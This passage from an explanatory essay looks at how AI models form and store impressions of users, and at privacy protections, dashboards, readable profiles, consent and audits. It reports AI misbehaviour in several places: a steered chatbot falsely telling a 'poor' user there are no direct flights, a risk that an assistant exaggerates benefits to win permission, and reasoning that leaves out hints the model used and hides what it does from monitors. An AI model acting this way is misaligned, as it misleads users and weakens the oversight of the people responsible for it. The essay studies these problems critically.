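Some information still has to leave the house. The supermarket sees her grocery order, and if the assistant asks a larger model for help, whoever runs that model sees the request. A backup may also copy the whole profile to the manufacturer's servers. Anyone who can unlock the device, including her son, a violent partner or a thief, can see the profile. Since the manufacturer writes the software, it could send out an update that uploads everything.

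Local storage also doesn't prevent manipulation, because an advertising program on Ruth's device could use her fears to sell her a loan without revealing them to the company.

### Sealed servers

The best models are too large for a phone. Designers can run them on servers with chips that encrypt the data in memory, so that even the company operating the server shouldn't be able to read it. Before sending anything, Ruth's device gets a signed fingerprint of the server's software from the chip. If this matches a version the company has published, the device encrypts her request so that only that server can read it, then sends it. The server produces an answer and deletes the request. Apple's Private Cloud Compute has handled some AI requests from its phones in a similar way since 2024, and Apple lets outside researchers inspect the server software.

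Ruth's profile could be stored between requests on her device, or on the company's servers, encrypted with a key that only her device has. Either way, the company could not hand over a readable copy in response to a legal demand for stored data.

This protection depends on the chip and the software working as intended. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that could let someone with physical access to a server, such as the company running it, extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD chips using equipment that cost less than $1,000. A fingerprint also shows only which program is running, so somebody has to read the published code to find out whether it keeps a copy of Ruth's request or uses it to choose ads. Even with perfect hardware, the company could still see when she used the assistant and roughly how much she sent.

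For most households, the best compromise is probably a profile on the device that sends only the relevant details to a sealed server. It gives a company much less data than ChatGPT's memory does, without deliberately making the assistant get Ruth's wishes wrong. But the profile would still include her son's late nights, and the design has no step for getting his consent.

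## Showing people how the system works and what it believes about them

Storing Ruth's profile on her own device protects it from other people, but she may still not know what it contains. A chatbot can also form an impression of her without storing it as a note. This impression exists only in the numbers the model computes while processing her messages, but it can change the answers she gets. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a display that shows people this impression next to the chat and lets them change it.

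### Reading a chatbot's impression of its user

Chen and colleagues used LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chatbot model from Meta. Meta had released the model's weights, so the researchers could run it themselves and record its internal numbers. The model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the current position in the conversation as a list of 5,120 numbers. To find out whether these lists contain information about the user, the researchers trained simple classifiers called linear probes. A probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and converts the score into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, using the score in place of the gap between two options. For example, if the probe for a university education produces a score of 2, it gives an 88% chance that the user went to university.

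To train the probes, the researchers needed conversations with users whose characteristics they knew. They couldn't find a suitable collection, so they generated 13,900 conversations by having language models play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They added an unfinished sentence to the end of each one, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained the probes on the numbers the model computed at that point. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations not used in training.

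Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, point out a weakness in this method. A language model that plays a woman conveys her gender mostly through stereotypes, so a probe trained on its conversations may have learned to detect stereotypes about women.

### Changing the impression

To change the impression, the researchers add a multiple of a fixed list of numbers, v, to the model's own list, x:

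new x = x + 8v

They do this at ten of the model's layers while it writes its reply. To test the method, they wrote 30 questions for each characteristic, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and had the model answer each one for two contrasting users. GPT-4 matched the answers to the correct users 93% to 100% of the time.

Some of the changes affected the information the chatbot gave as well as its tone. When the researchers asked about getting to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. When they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. A person who received that answer would have no reason to suspect that a richer user would get a different one.

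### What people did with the dashboard

Nineteen people used the system to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Each tried an ordinary chat, one with the dashboard, and one with a dashboard they could control.

After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about people's age group, education and gender 78% of the time. Several participants were surprised by its accuracy, but a fixed guess would have done better because the participants were so alike. All of them had degrees, 17 were aged 18 to 34, and 11 were women. Always guessing "university-educated adult woman" would have been correct about 86% of the time, assuming nobody was over 64. The dashboard was also less accurate for women than for men (59% against 70%, averaged over all turns).

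Even when the dashboard was wrong about a person, it could explain the chatbot's behaviour. One man, who hadn't mentioned his gender, kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model was treating him as a woman. He could correct this with one click.

Participants also found biases that the researchers hadn't expected. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status to low, and got a plan for eight days. Three people noticed that the answers became more detailed when they set the gender to male. Another participant, who got better answers after setting her gender to male, said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer didn't match who she was.

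Most participants strongly wanted to see the chatbot's impression of them, rating this 6.1 out of 7 on average. Five found it uncomfortable, and seven worried about their privacy, some of them because a company could use the same information to target advertisements. The group was small and mostly made up of students and researchers with a background in science or technology. Still, one participant made a good case for the dashboard, saying that if the chatbot always had such a model of her, she would rather be able to see and adjust it.

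### Guesses that direct questions miss

Ruth could try asking the chatbot what it has guessed about her. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested this on three newer models, using 14,000 conversations built from templates to control exactly what the user revealed. In some, the user gave no personal details but mentioned food, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people associate with a particular group.

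When the user then asked "What is my race?" or a similar question, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers. Yet the group could often be detected from the models' internal numbers. In Google's Gemma 2, a probe classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time after conversations with stereotypically Asian content, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones. The models' guess about the user's race could also affect what they wrote. When a user asked for a story about visiting a festival from "my culture", Meta's Llama 3.1 wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

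Telling the model the truth helped, but not always. When users stated their gender and then mentioned interests associated with another one, a probe on Llama read the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Adjusting the model's internal numbers towards the stated identity largely fixed this. For people who hadn't said anything about themselves, adjusting the numbers towards "no information" often failed, and the models' stories and recommendations mentioned the stereotyped group even more.

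This seriously limits consent. With this method, Ruth could replace a wrong guess with a fact about herself, but she couldn't reliably stop the model from guessing. People who want to keep a characteristic private would have to reveal it to correct the model.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, made some progress on removing models' guesses about their users. They asked five models for film recommendations after pairs of conversations that covered the same topics but differed in small cues, such as slang or a mention of a holiday. Cues that suggested a Black user or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues that suggested a White user didn't change any model's recommendations.

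They then compared the models' internal numbers across each pair. When the cues had a large effect on the recommendations, larger internal differences usually came with larger changes in the recommended films, with correlations as high as 0.87. The correlation was often close to zero when the cues had little effect. This comparison is useful to dashboard designers because a probe can detect information that the model never uses. However, it requires a neutral version of the same conversation, which nobody has for Ruth's real chats.

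Removing the difference from the model's numbers often reduced a cue's effect more than an instruction to ignore demographics did. The instruction occasionally made the recommendations more stereotyped. But whether the researchers could remove one characteristic's influence without changing another's depended heavily on the model and the characteristic. A product with a "don't guess my age" setting would need separate tests for each model it ran on.

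### Profiles in plain text

A designer could store what the system learns about a person as ordinary sentences instead of numbers that people can't read without a dashboard. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had one language model read a person's past ratings, such as which comments they found offensive, and write a short description of the values behind those ratings. A second model then predicted the person's other ratings from the description alone.

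To measure how much of the useful information in a person's ratings the profile preserves, they compared the prediction errors of models given different information about the person. Suppose the average error is 1.00 for a model given no information about Ruth, 0.80 for one given her past ratings, and 0.85 for one given her profile. The ratings reduce the error by 0.20 and the profile by 0.15, so the profile preserves 75% of the useful information.

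On the four large datasets tested, the best profiles preserved more than 70%. Only three of the datasets concern real people, because the fourth treats abstract values and duties as "raters". Profiles usually predicted people's ratings better than demographics did, except in a political survey where party loyalties were very informative.

Sorensen and colleagues also checked whether the profiles affected predictions sensibly. For instance, a profile that stresses individual liberty should make a model more likely to predict that someone approves of refusing a vaccine. Google's Gemini, a language model, matched profiles to predictions 80% to 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But nobody tested whether ordinary people could predict how editing their own profile would change the predictions.

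Some people may not need a profile of their own. For opinions about toxic chatbot replies and for the political survey, sorting people into eight shared profiles worked about as well as writing one for each person. An assistant could then store just three bits about Ruth, enough to record which of the eight profiles suits her best. On hate speech and moral judgements, where people disagree in more varied ways, shared profiles lost much more information. Someone with unusual needs, like C in Hibbard's example, would probably not fit any shared profile.

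### A profile that misread its subject

Plain text is also easier to move between systems. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, trained a model to summarise people's preferences and update the summary as new choices came in. Different language models could use the same summaries without retraining. If Ruth changed assistants, she could take her profile with her, but a company could sell it just as easily.

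Information from one setting didn't always help in another. Summaries based on conversations predicted which news articles people would choose 74.9% of the time, but summaries based on news choices predicted preferences in conversation only 51.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers had to pair similar people from two datasets for this test, so it doesn't show how well a summary of someone in one setting would predict the same person's choices in another.

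Liu and colleagues' case study is about someone who had chosen between comments in an American political forum and between films. A profile by Qwen3-8B, a general language model, described gun control as one of this person's main concerns, although they had rejected the long comment about it. It also described them as avoiding animation and children's films, although they had chosen *Home Alone* and *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*. Liu and colleagues think their own model described the person better, but they didn't ask the person.

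The mistakes are a good argument for readable profiles. Anyone could spot "avoids children's films" and delete it, but the same error would be nearly impossible to find in a list of thousands of numbers. The error about gun control is more worrying, because a politically active person might read it and agree.

The better profile has a problem too. It included instructions for future assistants to avoid presenting both sides as equally bad, and a note that the person enjoyed sarcasm about Donald Trump. Liu and colleagues count such detailed guidance as an advantage. Following it may please the person, but an assistant could end up telling them mainly what they already believed. If the person can read the profile, they can at least decide whether they want that.

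### Negotiating what the assistant may use

Reading their profile helps people after the system has collected their data. In *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users’ Privacy Preferences*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose that an assistant could also discuss the data with its user before using it.

In one example, a user wants a restaurant for an anniversary dinner. The assistant explains that it could make a more personal suggestion by looking through the user's past conversations, and asks permission. The user declines, so it lists popular romantic restaurants. When the same user later wants a quick lunch, the assistant doesn't look through the past conversations or ask again.

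The assistant treats the user's attitude to privacy as something to learn. It describes each situation using Nissenbaum's five questions about a flow of information, estimates how the user would value each possible action, and updates the estimate after every answer. Suppose it starts with a 50% chance that Ruth minds it reading her old chats. If people who mind would refuse 90% of the time and others 30% of the time, one refusal raises the chance to

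(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

and a second refusal raises it to 90%. If reading the chats is worth 2 to Ruth when she doesn't mind and −2 when she does, its expected value falls from 0 to −1 after the first refusal, so the assistant should stop.

This fits specific consent much better than a form people sign on the first day, because Ruth knows what the assistant would use and what she would get in return. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested the proposal on users, though, and they describe several ways it could go wrong. If the developer rewards the assistant for getting permission, it may learn to exaggerate the benefits or leave out the risks. They suggest rewarding it for describing the data flow accurately, whatever the user decides.

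An explanation can also reveal too much. If the assistant says it wants to share Ruth's activity data because she searched for diabetes products, anyone who sees the screen learns that she may have diabetes. A more general explanation would be safer but would tell Ruth less.

The assistant also has to collect data about how Ruth feels about data collection. Zhang and colleagues mention that advanced systems could use physiological signals for this, which would be more intrusive than reading old chats about restaurants. A simpler rule would apply a refusal to similar requests, but a permission only to the request she agreed to. The assistant would ask more often, but its mistakes would favor privacy. Neither rule gives a say to the person Ruth is having dinner with, whom the old conversations probably mention.

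### What published documents leave out

All these methods show people something about their own profile. Developers also publish information about the design of their systems. System cards, the reports that companies release with new models, mainly describe tests for dangerous abilities, bias and other problems, but they sometimes touch on user modelling. OpenAI's 2024 card for GPT-4o, for example, reported how often the model refused to guess things like a speaker's religion or intelligence from their voice. But Neplenbroek and colleagues' results suggest that a refusal to state a guess is weak evidence that the model hasn't made one.

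Released weights let outsiders check what a model infers about its users. The probes and internal measurements described above all require access to the weights, so nobody outside OpenAI could build the same kind of dashboard for the main ChatGPT models, whose weights are not public. Weights don't include the notes a company keeps about its users, the instructions it adds to each conversation, or the system that picks advertisements. Releasing them also lets anyone build a probe that sorts customers by apparent wealth.

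Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, including whether they trained on users' conversations. They must also keep technical documentation on the model's design, training and testing, which regulators can request but Ruth can't. Neither document has to list what the model infers about its users or how those inferences change its answers. Both describe the model, but much of what a company knows about Ruth is in the product built around it, such as ChatGPT's memory.

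### Seeing without control

Hibbard wants openness because the people who build powerful AI make decisions on everyone's behalf. But openness alone can't make a practice acceptable. If a company announced that its assistant hides direct flights from people who seem poor, the practice would be just as unfair, and announcing it would help only if someone could then stop it.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford make a broader version of this argument in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They think people too easily assume that seeing inside a system is enough to understand and govern it. Disclosure achieves little when the people who run a system can ignore criticism. It can also bury important facts among trivial ones, expose vulnerable people, and leave oversight to individuals. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the whole arrangement, including the code, the company, and the people and institutions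 around it.

This criticism only partly applies to Chen and colleagues' dashboard, because people can change what they see. But they can adjust only four characteristics, which the designers chose, in one conversation, and they have no say in what the company does with the rest of its data. One participant pointed out that a poor person might find it uncomfortable to set their own status to "low".

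Experiments with displays of the chatbot's own traits also suggest that people can understand a system better without acting differently. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested, with 246 people, displays of how strongly a chatbot's internal numbers pointed towards traits such as toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). People with a display judged the chatbot's behaviour more accurately, by about a third of a standard deviation, and were less overconfident. A display that changed during the conversation worked better than a fixed one.

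*Neural Transparency* (2025) tested a fixed display on about 80 people who were designing their own chatbots and found no detectable change in what they did. They wrote an average of 1.64 versions of the chatbot's instructions with the display and 1.58 without it, and sent about the same number of messages either way. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

### Displays that mislead

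A display can also mislead people into thinking they have seen everything. A dashboard with four characteristics won't show what the system may have inferred about religion or debt. A written profile may be incomplete too, as OpenAI acknowledges about its memory summary. If a company keeps both Ruth's past choices and the profile it wrote from them, correcting the profile may not change how the system treats her.

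People are also poor judges of whether a description fits them. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students identical personality sketches but told them each one was individual. The students rated the sketches' accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. Karny and colleagues cite more recent evidence that explanations make people trust an AI system more, even when the explanations misrepresent how it works. In Chen and colleagues' study, ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it had guessed their characteristics, although a chatbot can guess a user's age correctly and still give bad advice.

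A designer could reduce this effect by asking Ruth for her own view before showing her the system's guess. Each entry could also link to the messages it came from, so she could check the evidence. To test whether people's approval is a reliable sign that an entry is accurate, researchers could mix in a few entries from someone else's profile and count how many people accept them.

Many recent chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer, but reading it may not reveal how they use a profile. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. Readable reasoning can also leave things out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions, and when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned it only about 25% of the time. Ruth's assistant could similarly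 give a sensible reason for picking a cheap hotel and omit its guess that she is poor. Probes don't depend on the written reasoning, so they may become more important if it becomes less informative, but someone with access to the model has to build and check them.

### Audits and corrections

An independent auditor can find problems that no single user could see. Suppose a chatbot tells 90% of the users it believes are rich about direct flights, but only 80% of those it believes are poor. Each user sees only their own answer. An auditor who ran 1,000 conversations for each group would expect to find a difference of 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

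Auditors need enough access to do this well. Stephen Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send questions to a model will miss important faults. Neplenbroek and colleagues, for example, learned almost nothing from direct questions but a lot from examining the internal numbers.

Auditing also has to be hard to avoid. Since 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish the results of an independent bias audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it gives employers a lot of discretion over whether their tools are covered.

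Audits protect groups, but Ruth also needs a way to fix her own profile. The GDPR gives people the right to see their personal data and have inaccuracies corrected. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice strengthened the right to an explanation in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. This right covers automated decisions with significant effects, so it probably wouldn't apply to a restaurant recommendation.

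An inference is harder to correct than a fact. Ruth can prove her date of birth, but she has no document showing that she values comfort more than money. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law gives people too little control over what companies infer about them. They propose requiring companies to justify risky inferences in advance by explaining why the data is relevant and the method reliable.

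A simpler solution for a personal assistant is to let Ruth's own statement override the inference. If she is wrong about herself, the main harm is that her assistant serves her less well. This wouldn't work in Hibbard's shared system, where people could gain influence over everyone else by exaggerating how much they care. There, somebody would have to decide when to believe a person's correction, and the person would need a way to appeal.
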